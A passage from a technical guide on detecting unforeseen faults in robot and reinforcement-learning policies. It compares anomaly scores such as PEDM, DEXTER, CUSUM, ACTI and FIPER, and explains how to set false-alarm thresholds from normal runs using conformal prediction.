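Even a uniform guarantee can require far too many samples. Garov and Chaudhuri cover the normal region with cubes small enough that one recorded sample clears the whole cube. With n readings per input, they need at most (2√n·R/τ)ⁿ cubes. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap, this bound is 800 cubes for two readings, and about 900,000 samples are enough to get the false alarm rate below 1% with 99% confidence. For the arm's 25 readings, the bound is 10⁵⁰ cubes. The number of samples calculated this way is sufficient but not necessary, and the arm would probably need far fewer because many of its readings move together.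 An engineer who relied on that would have to show it for the arm in question.

### Whether real disturbances satisfy the assumptions

These theorems describe the worst case, in which an opponent who knows the algorithm picks the hardest pair for it. Faults such as a worn bearing aren't chosen this way. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors work reasonably well in practice and suggest that real data may have favourable properties such as separation, but they acknowledge that their results don't yet explain this success across the variety of applications and benchmarks.

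Zhang and colleagues are also optimistic about separation. They argue that sampling from a distribution of animal and vehicle photographs would never produce a picture of a house number, so the two distributions don't overlap. They therefore attribute a detector's confusion between them to a poor estimate of P. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the pictures makes the two distributions overlap everywhere.

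This reply is correct but matters less than it seems to. Two normal curves with equal standard deviations, and means ten standard deviations apart, overlap everywhere, yet a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies only about one reading in 3.5 million. The practical difficulty depends on how much probability the distributions share, which may be negligible for photographs and house numbers.

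A more serious problem is that benchmark designers choose Q, and often choose one that is obviously different from P. But disturbances to a robot come in every size. A box may weigh twenty times as much as in training, or only 2% more, so the resulting readings need not differ from normal ones by any minimum amount.

To rely on separation, the robot arm's builders would have to specify exactly what the monitor receives, including units and the number of past steps, because distances depend on these choices. They would then have to justify a value of τ without using Q. They couldn't do this by listing the possible causes of a fall, since the list would leave out the unforeseen ones. Reasoning from the harm itself is more promising. In normal runs the box stays within a few millimetres (an invented figure) of its place in the gripper, and it has to leave that place before it can fall. Every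 cause of a fall, including those nobody has named, must therefore move the readings some distance from normal.

The argument is valid only if the sensors report the box's position correctly. If a position sensor freezes, the box can fall while its recorded position stays normal. The builders would need independent evidence that the sensors work, perhaps from a second sensor of a different type. They would also need to show that the readings leave the normal region early enough for the fallback to help.

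They would also need enough data. The theorems assume independent samples, but successive steps of an episode depend heavily on one another. Treating each episode as one sample avoids this problem, but a 50-step episode is then one input of 1,250 numbers, and the bound on the number of cubes grows accordingly.

Establishing smoothness would require similar work. Ordinary sensor noise tends to smooth out a distribution, which helps with one condition of the theorem, but it also makes normal and abnormal inputs overlap, which breaks the other. A frozen sensor has no noise, and all its probability is on one value, so Q has no density, let alone a smooth one.

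### The assumption inside every score

A monitor that estimates P and raises the alarm wherever its density is low still relies on assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh show that this is true even if the estimate is perfect, because density depends on how engineers choose to represent the data.

Suppose an arm's normal speeds are spread evenly between 1 and 2 metres a second. Every speed in that range has the same density, so an alarm that flags low density treats them all alike. The engineers could record the same information about the same runs as the time taken to travel a metre, or as kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of the speed. If they record time, the density is four times as high for the fastest movements as for the slowest, and the alarm goes off for slow ones. If they record energy, the density is twice as high for the slowest movements as for the fastest, and the alarm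 goes off for fast ones.

If Q were known, the best score would be the ratio of densities q(x)/p(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio gives the highest detection rate for any chosen false alarm rate. Changing the units doesn't affect it, since both densities change by the same factor. But when the event is unforeseen, someone has to guess q. As Le Lan and Dinh note, scoring by low density amounts to guessing that q is constant, meaning that events are spread evenly over all possible inputs in whatever units the engineers chose.

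Every other score also detects some kinds of event better than others. A monitor that measures the distance to the nearest recorded state works well if unforeseen events lead to states far from the recorded ones. The score |z| detects events that push a reading towards its extremes, so it misses the frozen sensor. Fang and colleagues conclude from their theorems that nobody should expect a detection algorithm to work everywhere, and that different situations need different algorithms. More normal runs will improve the estimate of p, but q remains the engineer's guess about how an unforeseen event will differ from normal operation.

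## Choose what the monitor measures

Builders can fit several kinds of score using only normal runs. A score may measure how unusual the current state is, how badly a model predicts the next state, how much several models disagree, how the readings behave over a short period, or how much small deviations add up to over time.

### Distance and density of single states

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state lies from the average normal state, allowing for how much each reading varies and which readings vary together:

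z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the current state, μ the average normal state and Σ the covariance matrix of the normal states. Suppose two readings each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are 1, the score is about 1.05. If one is 1 and the other is −1, the score is 20, although neither value is unusual by itself.

This score assumes that normal states form a single elliptical cloud. If a joint normally moves in a circle, its average position is the centre, which it never reaches in normal operation. A fault that put the joint there would score 0, the lowest possible value.

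Kernel density estimation drops this assumption. It places a small bump of probability, K, on each of the n recorded states and adds the bumps up:

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ), score = −log p(x)

The centre of the circle now scores high, provided the bumps are narrow enough. However, the method gets worse as the number of readings grows, because the recorded states lie further apart. Another option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The score is the reconstruction error. This assumes that the network reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, but it sometimes reconstructs them well.

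All these scores treat each state separately, so shuffling the steps of an episode would leave the set of scores unchanged. They cannot detect an event that takes the system through normal states in an abnormal order.

Density scores can also flag normal states because they are rare. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tested several of these scores on Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart moves briefly at the start of each episode and then stays almost still, so the normal opening moves are rare in the data and get high anomaly scores. Under severe changes to masses, forces or actions, the policy corrected for the change and kept the pole among familiar states. A score based on a single Gaussian distribution had an AUROC of 0.39, worse than guessing.

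### Error in predicting the next state

In the same 2023 work, Haider and colleagues introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which later studies adopted as a standard baseline. They recorded 50 normal episodes and used 45 of them to train five neural networks. Each network takes the current state and action and returns a Gaussian distribution over the next state. At every step, the monitor draws 200 guesses from each network and compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows. The score is the error of the best guess:

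score = min over all guesses ŝ of (1/d)·‖ŝ − sₜ₊₁‖²

where d is the number of readings. Taking the minimum means that one accurate guess is enough for the step to count as normal.

For the robot arm, a model that had seen only light boxes would predict that the box rises with the gripper, so a heavy box that lagged behind would raise the score. PEDM's AUROC for severe disturbances was 0.96 on Cartpole and between 0.85 and 0.93 on three other simulated robots. It was close to 0.5 for disturbances of about 1%, but these hardly affected the policy's reward.

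PEDM assumes that an event will break the usual relation between state, action and next state by more than the model's ordinary error. A constant sensor offset may not do this. If a sensor adds b to every reading, the reported change from one step to the next is

(sₜ₊₁ + b) − (sₜ + b) = sₜ₊₁ − sₜ

and the offset cancels. The error rises only if the same action has a different effect at the reported state than at the true one. An arm whose sensor places the gripper five centimetres too far left can therefore move across the table with normal prediction errors, until the gripper closes and the box doesn't follow.

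Slow drift is difficult for the same reason. In seven environments, PEDM's AUROC for sensor drift ranged from 0.57 to 1.00, and in five it was below 0.80. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, proposed predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead, which gives drift time to build up. The longer horizons helped with sensor drift in their experiments, but a monitor that compares the present with a prediction made 20 steps earlier can take 20 steps or more to respond.

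### Disagreement within an ensemble

A monitor can also measure how far the predictions of M separately trained models are from their own average, s̄:

score = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

The score relies on the models agreeing where they had plenty of training data and disagreeing elsewhere. The formula doesn't include the actual next state, so the monitor can compute the score before the system carries out the action. But for the same reason, a change in the dynamics doesn't affect the score as long as the states and actions remain familiar. If three models predict that the box will rise by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 centimetres and it doesn't move, the disagreement is still only about 0.007.

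Models can also make the same wrong prediction in unfamiliar states. When Haider and colleagues used the spread of PEDM's predictions as the score instead of their error, the AUROC for severe disturbances fell from 0.96 to 0.49 on Cartpole and from 0.89 to 0.48 on Reacher, a simulated arm. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) likewise object that scores based on uncertainty miss improbable transitions about which the models are confident. They instead estimate how likely each transition was in training. Despite the title, their method cannot guarantee a detection rate for every unforeseen event, because they calibrate it on normal transitions alone.

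### Statistics over a window of time

The alarm on extreme values missed the sensor frozen at its mean because each reading was normal on its own. A statistic computed over several steps can detect the fault, because ten identical readings in a row are abnormal.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector called DEXTER on this idea. It takes the last ten values of each reading and computes a large set of statistics from them, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores the statistics. This method splits the normal data at random values, again and again, and measures how many splits it takes to separate a new point from the rest. Unusual points take fewer. There is one forest for each reading, and the final score is their average:

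score = (1/d)·(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d)

where a₁ is the score from the first reading's forest, and so on.

The test of DEXTER added noise to the readings throughout an episode and changed only the noise's pattern partway through. At first the noise at each step was independent of the rest. Later it depended on the noise one or two steps before, as a smudge on a lens causes similar errors from one moment to the next. In the simplest version of the test, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 for the one-step pattern and 0.83 for the two-step pattern, while PEDM's was 0.51 and 0.50.

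Nasvytis and colleagues also compared DEXTER and PEDM on five kinds of disturbance from the 2023 work, each at a minor and a severe level, on both Cartpole and Reacher. DEXTER did better in nine of the ten minor cases, and PEDM did better in nine of the ten severe ones. They suggest combining the two methods. However, DEXTER's AUROC was higher for the minor version of a disturbance than for the severe version in nine of the ten cases. A stronger disturbance should be easier to detect, so DEXTER may have been responding partly to normal changes over the course of an episode.

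DEXTER is based on the assumption that an event will change the short-term pattern of individual readings. Because it examines each reading separately, it can miss a fault that changes only how readings relate to one another. It also averages the forests' scores, which weakens the signal from a fault in a single sensor. With the arm's 25 readings, a rise of 0.25 in one forest's score raises the average by only 0.01.

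Much of what DEXTER computes may be unnecessary. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replaced its 794 statistics per reading with two: the mean of the window and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones. They report about 600 times less computation, and accuracy about five percentage points higher on average than strong competing methods. A frozen sensor produces the maximum similarity, which a noisy working sensor would hardly ever reach.

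### Accumulated deviation

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and is useful for small changes that last. It starts from another statistic e, such as a prediction error, and adds up the amount by which e exceeds its normal average ν plus an allowance k:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Suppose ν is 1 and k is 0.2. An event that raises the average of e to 1.5 adds about 0.3 per step, so the sum reaches about 6 after 20 steps. An event that raises it only to 1.1 is within the allowance, so the sum keeps returning to zero. A single spike to 3 adds 1.8, which disappears after nine normal steps. This version also misses events that lower e, and it can't detect anything that leaves e unchanged.

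CUSUM also assumes that ν stays the same throughout normal operation. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, a study of sensor drift, Hong (2026) applied CUSUM to prediction errors and got false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift, because the normal error level changed over time. Builders can subtract the normal error for each stage of an episode before adding up the rest, or set a higher threshold, so Hong goes too far in calling methods like CUSUM "fundamentally unsuited" to prediction errors.

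### How the winner changes with the fault

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight readings and four possible actions. They covered all the kinds of score described above, plus one that measures how quickly the spacecraft's path diverges from similar recorded paths. They fitted every detector on the same 30 normal episodes and tested it on 20 episodes for each of nine faults, comparing each disturbed step with the same step of a normal run.

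| Fault | What happens | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every reading becomes noisy | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Mixed-up readings | Some readings appear at the wrong times | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings fall to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is too large | PEDM | 0.927 |
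| Stuck actuator | The engine ignores new commands | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Gradual drift | Movements slowly become too large | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Delayed observations | Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Movements are too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

A density score did best on the stuck actuator, although the fault is in the engine, because the wrong actions soon took the spacecraft into unusual states. The main record contained the policy's commands but not the actions the engine carried out, so no detector could compare the two.

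The choice of detector mattered less than the table suggests. PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.874 over the nine faults, and picking the best detector for each fault after seeing the results would have given an average of 0.893. On the five faults where PEDM wasn't the best, it trailed the best detector by only about 0.035 on average. The larger problem is that even the best of the eight detectors did poorly on the faults in the last two rows.

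The results also depend on the size of each fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when the spacecraft's movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but 0.608 when they were 1.15 times. The order of the detectors could easily be different with another simulator or policy, since Mittag and colleagues used only one of each. They describe the results as a demonstration of their test framework, not a general ranking.

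### Why a late reading looks normal

Delayed observations show what the action adds to a score. Suppose a simplified lander gains 1 metre per second of upward speed at each step with its engine on, and loses 1 with it off. The engine is off for two steps, on for two and off for two, so the true speeds are −3, −4, −5, −4, −3, −4 and −5. From step 3, every reading arrives two steps late:

| Step | Engine | Reported speed | Predicted next speed | Next reported speed |
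|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | On | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | On | −4 | −3 | −5 |
| 5 | Off | −5 | −6 | −4 |
| 6 | Off | −4 | −5 | −3 |

Each reported speed is common in normal flight, so a density score stays low. The speed also always changes by 1, as it does in normal flight, so a model that predicts the next speed from the current speed alone would not detect a fault. A model that also receives the engine command mispredicts the speed by 2 at every step. If the engine had stayed off, even this model's predictions would have matched the reported speeds.

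Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew later tested this fault more thoroughly in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). On LunarLander, kernel density had an AUROC of 0.509 and a transition model without actions had 0.517. A single model with actions reached 0.688, and PEDM reached 0.733. On Breakout, a simple video game, PEDM reached only 0.540, while a version of DEXTER with CUSUM reached 0.720. Including the action evidently isn't always enough to detect the fault, or always necessary.

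In both studies, the researchers delayed the readings in a finished recording, so the policy had acted on current information. A policy that received late readings might fly badly enough to reach unusual states, which a density score could detect.

### What improved on PEDM

The main purpose of the later study was to test a new score, action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI). Its inspiration comes from physics, where some processes look very different when run backwards. ACTI trains one model to predict the next state and another to work out the previous state, then compares how probable the two models make each transition:

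iₜ = log q_forward(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_reverse(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

It measures how many standard deviations iₜ is from its normal average at that step of the episode, ignoring the sign, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. It was also more than 100 times faster, at 1.7 microseconds per transition. Its advantage was greatest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827.

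The reverse model did not measurably contribute to this advantage. With the same processing, the forward model alone had an average AUROC 0.002 higher, which was not a statistically significant difference, and raised alarms about two steps earlier. The researchers therefore recommend the forward-only version. Without this comparison, they would have credited the improvement to the wrong part of their method.

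Averaging over time mattered much more. At the middle fault severity, extending the average from one step to 20 raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but added about four steps of delay. If 20 successive scores were independent, averaging them would reduce their random variation by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. PEDM uses the error of a single step, so averaging its score might bring its performance much closer to ACTI's.

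Comparing each step with the normal average for that step added 0.009. This is easy in a simulator, where every episode starts in a similar way, but a robot that works continuously may have no common starting point from which to count steps.

Including the action raised the score by only 0.010 on average, probably because the policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state. The gain was much larger with delayed observations on LunarLander, where ACTI scored about 0.68 and its version without actions scored 0.517.

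The main comparison covered only four fault types: sensor noise, sensor dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. The researchers chose them before testing any detector, because these were the ones whose severity they could control in all six environments. But none of the four changes the dynamics, and the best detector had already reached 0.919 or more on each of them in the earlier benchmark. The 0.958 is therefore weak evidence of how well detectors handle the hardest faults. On action-dependent dynamics in Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, no detector exceeded 0.65.

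### Can prediction errors reveal a slow oscillation?

Hong looked at sensor errors that come and go. The experiments used four simulated walking or running robots, and a small neural network that predicted the next state from the current state and action. At step 300 of 1,000, a drift began in the velocity readings. It either grew steadily or swung back and forth every 100 steps:

steady drift = ε·t, oscillating drift = ε·sin(2π·0.01·t)

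where t counts the steps since the drift began.

Hong tried 16 values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.5. The monitors tracked a smoothed prediction error, its variance, or whether the errors exceeded a high percentile of normal errors. All detected the steady drift once ε was large enough, and none detected the oscillation at any value. Hong concludes that periodic drift is "fundamentally invisible" to monitors of this kind because the positive and negative deviations cancel.

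The same ε gives the two drifts different sizes. With ε at 0.01, the steady drift reaches 7 by the end of the episode, while the oscillation never exceeds 0.01. Size only partly explains which drifts the monitors detect. On one robot, the most sensitive monitors detected a steady drift that reached only about 0.2 (ε around 0.0003) but missed an oscillation of 0.5.

Cancellation is a poor explanation because the monitors used squared errors, so deviations of 0.5 and −0.5 each add 0.25. Haider and colleagues also provide evidence against it. PEDM, a prediction-error monitor, detected random sensor noise with an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 in all seven of their environments. In the benchmark they used, that noise averaged zero in five of the seven, so it also cancelled over time.

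A more likely reason is that the oscillation was slow. Even with ε at 0.5, it changed the readings by at most about 0.03 from one step to the next. Squared, that is about 0.001, less than 1% of the normal error of 0.163 on that robot. If the oscillation took four steps instead of 100, the change could reach about 0.7 per step and its square about 0.5, three times the normal error. Hong tested only one frequency. The drift could also affect the prediction by giving the network a wrong velocity, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

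Changing the network's size did not affect Hong's result, but Hong did not test networks with memory or other kinds of model, and acknowledges that the findings may not extend to them. The experiments therefore support only the claim that monitors checking one-step predictions from a small network can miss a slow oscillation in velocity sensors, even a fairly large one. This is still a useful warning, because sensors can drift slowly with temperature. Since the drift affected only the velocity readings, a monitor might easily detect it by comparing each reported velocity with the change in the corresponding position.

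### Cover each channel

Builders can list the channels through which an unforeseen event could reach the monitor's data, even though they can't list the events themselves. The monitor can detect a change in the surroundings, such as a new obstacle, only if the change affects the readings or the way the system moves.

| Channel | Example | What to measure | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
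| Sensors | A frozen or noisy reading | Window statistics, and agreement between related readings | A slow drift that affects related readings alike |
| Actuators | A motor that ignores commands | The difference between the commanded and actual movement | A fault in a motor that the policy isn't using |
| Dynamics | A heavier box | Prediction error given state and action | A change smaller than the model's normal error |
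| Timing | Readings that arrive late | The time stamp on each reading, and prediction error given state and action | A delay inside the sensor while the policy repeats one action |

Some of these measurements require extra hardware or logging, which may be more valuable than a better score. A sensor that measures what the motor actually did makes a stuck actuator much easier to find, and time stamps can reveal most delays directly. The eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench had neither.

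A density score is also worth considering because it can detect unfamiliar states in which every transition is predictable. But when Mittag and colleagues combined ACTI with a score for unusual state-action pairs, with equal weights, the AUROC didn't improve and alarms came almost five steps later.

Builders can instead give each score its own alarm, so that low values in some scores don't dilute a high value in another. But four scores that each raise a false alarm on 1% of normal steps may together raise one on as many as 4%. Reducing each score's rate to 0.25% keeps the total at or below 1% but makes every score less sensitive. For a single reading that follows a standard normal distribution, the threshold rises from 2.576 to 3.023, and the detection rate for a shift of three standard deviations falls from 66% to 49%.

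The combined false-alarm rate depends on how often the scores' false alarms coincide. Builders can measure it by running all the scores on the same fresh normal episodes and counting the steps on which at least one raises an alarm. A new score adds little to this rate if its false alarms mostly coincide with existing ones. Otherwise it adds more, so it should cover a channel that the other scores don't.

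## Set the alarm threshold from normal runs

Once builders have a score, they must choose the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. They can use normal runs alone to set a threshold that holds the false alarm rate near a chosen target. The calculation takes one line, but its result depends on which runs they use and whether they count false alarms per step or per episode.

### Divide the episodes before scoring them

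Suppose the robot arm's builders have recorded 2,000 normal episodes. They need three separate sets:

- The fitting set is for training the score, for example the models whose prediction errors the monitor will use.
- The calibration set provides fresh normal scores, from which the builders choose the threshold.
- The test set is for counting false alarms once the score and the threshold are final.

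The data used to fit the monitor can't also be used to set its threshold, because scores on that data are too low. For example, if the score is the distance to the nearest recorded state, every fitting state scores zero. The threshold would then be zero, and practically every new state would raise the alarm. The problem is milder when the score is a trained network's error, which is usually smaller on the transitions the network learned from.

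Each episode should go entirely into one set. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so splitting the data by step would put near-copies of the fitting data into the calibration set.

If none of 299 normal test episodes raises an alarm, the builders can be 95% confident that the monitor's false-alarm rate is below 1% per episode. If the rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no alarms would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. If the builders change the threshold after seeing the result, those episodes become calibration data, and they need new episodes for testing.

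### A 1% rate per step can stop almost every episode

The simplest method is the percentile rule. The builders pool the scores from every step of the calibration set and set the threshold at the value that 1% of the scores exceed. Mittag and colleagues used a high percentile of normal scores as the threshold for most of the detectors in OOD-RL-Bench.

This controls only the false alarm rate per step. Over 500 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

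1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The arm would stop needlessly in more than 99% of its normal episodes. To bring that down to 1%, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.002%, or one in 50,000 steps.

False alarms tend to cluster, because one odd movement can push up the score for many steps in a row. If they all fell in the same few episodes, a 1% rate per step could mean that only 1% of episodes had an alarm. The rate per step is therefore a very poor guide to the rate per episode.

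The builders can avoid this problem by keeping only the highest score from each calibration episode. An episode raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so they can control the false-alarm rate per episode directly, however strongly the steps depend on one another. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* to prove a bound on false alarms. The drawback is that a million recorded steps yield only 2,000 scores for setting the threshold.

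Longer episodes also have more chances to produce a high score, so the calibration episodes should have the same mix of lengths as those in operation. A robot that works without a break has no natural episodes, so its builders could cut the recordings into eight-hour shifts and set a false alarm rate per shift.

### Split conformal prediction

With one number per episode, the percentile rule needs only a small correction, which comes from a method called split conformal prediction. Let n be the number of calibration episodes and a the target false alarm rate per episode. The builders sort the n highest scores from smallest to largest and set the threshold at the score in position

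k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The method assumes that the calibration episodes and the new normal episode are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 episodes was equally likely. Independent episodes recorded under identical conditions satisfy this. If all n + 1 scores are ranked from lowest to highest, the new episode's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. Leaving ties aside, it exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above k, which has probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). The formula picks the smallest k that keeps this probability at or below a.

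For example, with 19 calibration episodes and a target of 10%, k is 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. A new normal episode raises the alarm if its score ranks 19th or 20th out of 20, counting from the lowest, which has a probability of 10%. This doesn't depend on the shape of the score's distribution or on how good the score is, so it would hold even if the scores were random numbers.

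The correction matters most when there are few calibration episodes. With 100 episodes, the uncorrected 99th percentile is the 99th-lowest score, which a new normal episode exceeds with probability 2/101, nearly twice the 1% target. The formula uses the highest score instead, which lowers that probability to 1/101.

A target false-alarm rate of a needs at least 1/a − 1 calibration episodes, which is 99 for a 1% rate and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, k is larger than n and no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold. The only valid threshold is then infinite, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

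### An average guarantee

The 1% rate is an average over all the calibration sets the builders might have recorded. They have only one, and the threshold set from it may give a higher rate.

With exactly 99 episodes, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. Consider the score that a share x of all normal episodes exceed. The true false alarm rate is above x only if all 99 calibration scores happened to fall below that value, which has probability

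(1 − x)⁹⁹

For x = 0.01 this is about 0.37, so there is about a 37% chance that the true rate is above the 1% target. For x = 0.03 it is about 0.05, so there is still about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3%.

More episodes narrow the spread. With 999 episodes, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true rate has a 5% chance of exceeding about 1.6%. Builders who want to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1% can set the threshold at the highest score from 299 episodes, by the same arithmetic as for the test set. The average rate is then 1 in 300, so the monitor is less sensitive than it would be at an average rate of 1%.

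### Thresholds that change during the task

A constant threshold has to be above the scores at the noisiest moment of a normal episode. Suppose the arm's score averages 1 while it reaches for the box, with a typical deviation of 0.2, and averages 4 while the gripper closes, with a typical deviation of 1 (invented figures). A threshold of 7 suits the grasp, but a score of 3 during the reach wouldn't trigger the alarm, even though it is ten typical deviations above the average.

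A time-varying threshold, or conformal band, avoids this. The builders divide the calibration episodes in two. From one half they compute the mean score μₜ and a typical deviation sₜ at each step t. For each episode i in the other half, they find its largest excess over the mean, measured in typical deviations:

Rᵢ = max over t of (scoreᵢ,ₜ − μₜ)/sₜ

They then choose h from these values by the conformal rule and set the threshold at step t to μₜ + h·sₜ. With h = 3, the threshold would be 1.6 during the reach and 7 during the grasp. Each episode still contributes a single number, so the limit still applies to the rate per episode. The band requires step 100 to fall at roughly the same stage of the task in every episode.

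Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built such a band into FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robots that learned from human demonstrations instead of by reinforcement. The threshold method still applies, because it depends only on the scores. FAIL-Detect uses only successful runs to train the score and set the band, with a target false alarm rate of 5%.

Its best score, logpZO, comes from a network trained to turn observations from the demonstrations into standard Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output vector, which tends to be too long for ordinary Gaussian noise when the observation is unfamiliar.

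Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a sudden ten-centimetre shift of the camera, and on two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a builder has to choose one score beforehand.

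Xu and colleagues also tried the band on STAC, an older detector that compares each action plan with the one before and adds up the differences. This total rises during every episode, so a constant threshold high enough for the end of a normal run is far too high near the start. On a task where the robot places a square nut on a peg, STAC took 352 steps on average to flag a failure with a constant threshold and 119 with the band. Successful runs lasted about 151 steps. The band shortened detection time in all eight simulated settings, but weighted accuracy fell in three of them.

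The real-robot experiments had only 12 to 23 runs available for calibrating the band's width, and a 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19. With 12 runs, even a threshold set at the highest value gives an average false-alarm rate of 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

### FIPER requires two warnings

FIPER, a system by Römer and colleagues, also monitors policies trained by imitation and uses only successful runs. It computes two scores and raises the alarm only when both exceed their thresholds at the same time.

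The observation score is the distance between the outputs of two networks. The first has random, fixed weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on observations from successful runs. The distance tends to grow when the observation is unfamiliar.

The action score measures how undecided the policy is. These policies produce actions partly at random, so FIPER draws a batch of plans for the same observation, sorts the planned positions into small cells of space and computes the entropy:

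entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of plans in each cell. If 32 plans all fall in one cell, the entropy is 0. If half go to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, it is 1, and if every plan has a cell to itself, it is 5. A policy with two good options therefore scores much lower than one whose plans scatter everywhere. Many policies trained by reinforcement learning return a single fixed action for each state, and for them this score would always be 0.

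FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. It therefore raises no more false alarms than either score would alone, but it misses any event that pushes only one sum over its threshold.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, with three kinds of threshold and targets from 1% to 10%. They also tried raising the alarm when either score was too high. The alarm time is averaged over the detected failures and given as a share of the longest allowed episode.

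| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores are high | Constant, from highest scores | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Both scores are high | Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either score is high | Band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either score is high | Constant, from highest scores | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
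| Either score is high | Separate for each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

FIPER's headline balanced accuracy, 0.78, comes from the third row. The best of four competing methods, logpZO, reached 0.69. The proof of the false alarm bound doesn't cover that row's thresholds, which are set separately for each step, for the same reason that a 1% rate per step doesn't limit the rate per episode. The proof does cover the band, which reached the same accuracy with fewer false alarms, but also fewer detections and later warnings. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and the kind of threshold based on results from the test tasks, which favours every method in the comparison.

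Even the two thresholds covered by the proof gave more false alarms than the targets of 1% to 10%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only to successful runs under the calibration conditions. Most test runs, including all 40 on real robots, had changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The real tasks also had only 10 calibration runs each, and under the conformal rule, 10 runs can't support a target below 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

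Another possible cause is that Römer and colleagues trained the observation score on the same runs they used for calibration. They acknowledge that the proof strictly requires separate runs, but report that sharing them worked well. Sharing probably did little harm when an alarm required both scores to be high, because the action score needs hardly any fitting and can limit false alarms by itself. It may have contributed to the many false alarms when either score could raise an alarm alone.

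### How PEDM ranked first and fired late

A stricter threshold delays the alarm, sometimes by most of the episode. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but it raised alarms late when Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest prediction error on held-out normal data. Each episode had 334 steps left when the fault began, and PEDM took 272 of them on average to raise the alarm, counting episodes without an alarm as 334. It raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes with the fault that made movements too large only when the main engine fired.

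A detector based on window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, and took 49 steps. When every movement was too large, the two detectors had similar AUROCs of 0.927 and 0.899, but PEDM took 297 steps and window statistics took 27.

AUROC measures how often a disturbed step scores higher than a single normal step. To keep false alarms rare over whole episodes, the threshold must be higher than all of the several hundred scores in almost every normal episode, so a disturbed step is much less likely to exceed it. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, successive scores are independent, and a fault raises the average by 1.6. The AUROC is then about 0.87, close to PEDM's. For a 1% false alarm rate per 500-step episode, the threshold must be about 4.1 above the normal average. Only 0.6% of disturbed steps exceed it, so the first alarm takes about 165 steps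 on average.

If builders average the last 20 scores before setting the threshold, the alarm comes after about a dozen disturbed steps under the same assumptions, and the false alarm rate is no higher. They should therefore try averaging before they accept more false alarms.

PEDM's threshold also protected less against false alarms than it seems to. Mittag and colleagues had 30 normal episodes in total. Even if they had held out all 30, a new normal episode would have had a 1 in 31 chance of scoring higher than all of them, a false alarm rate of about 3%. An operator who wanted a 1% rate would have needed a higher threshold.

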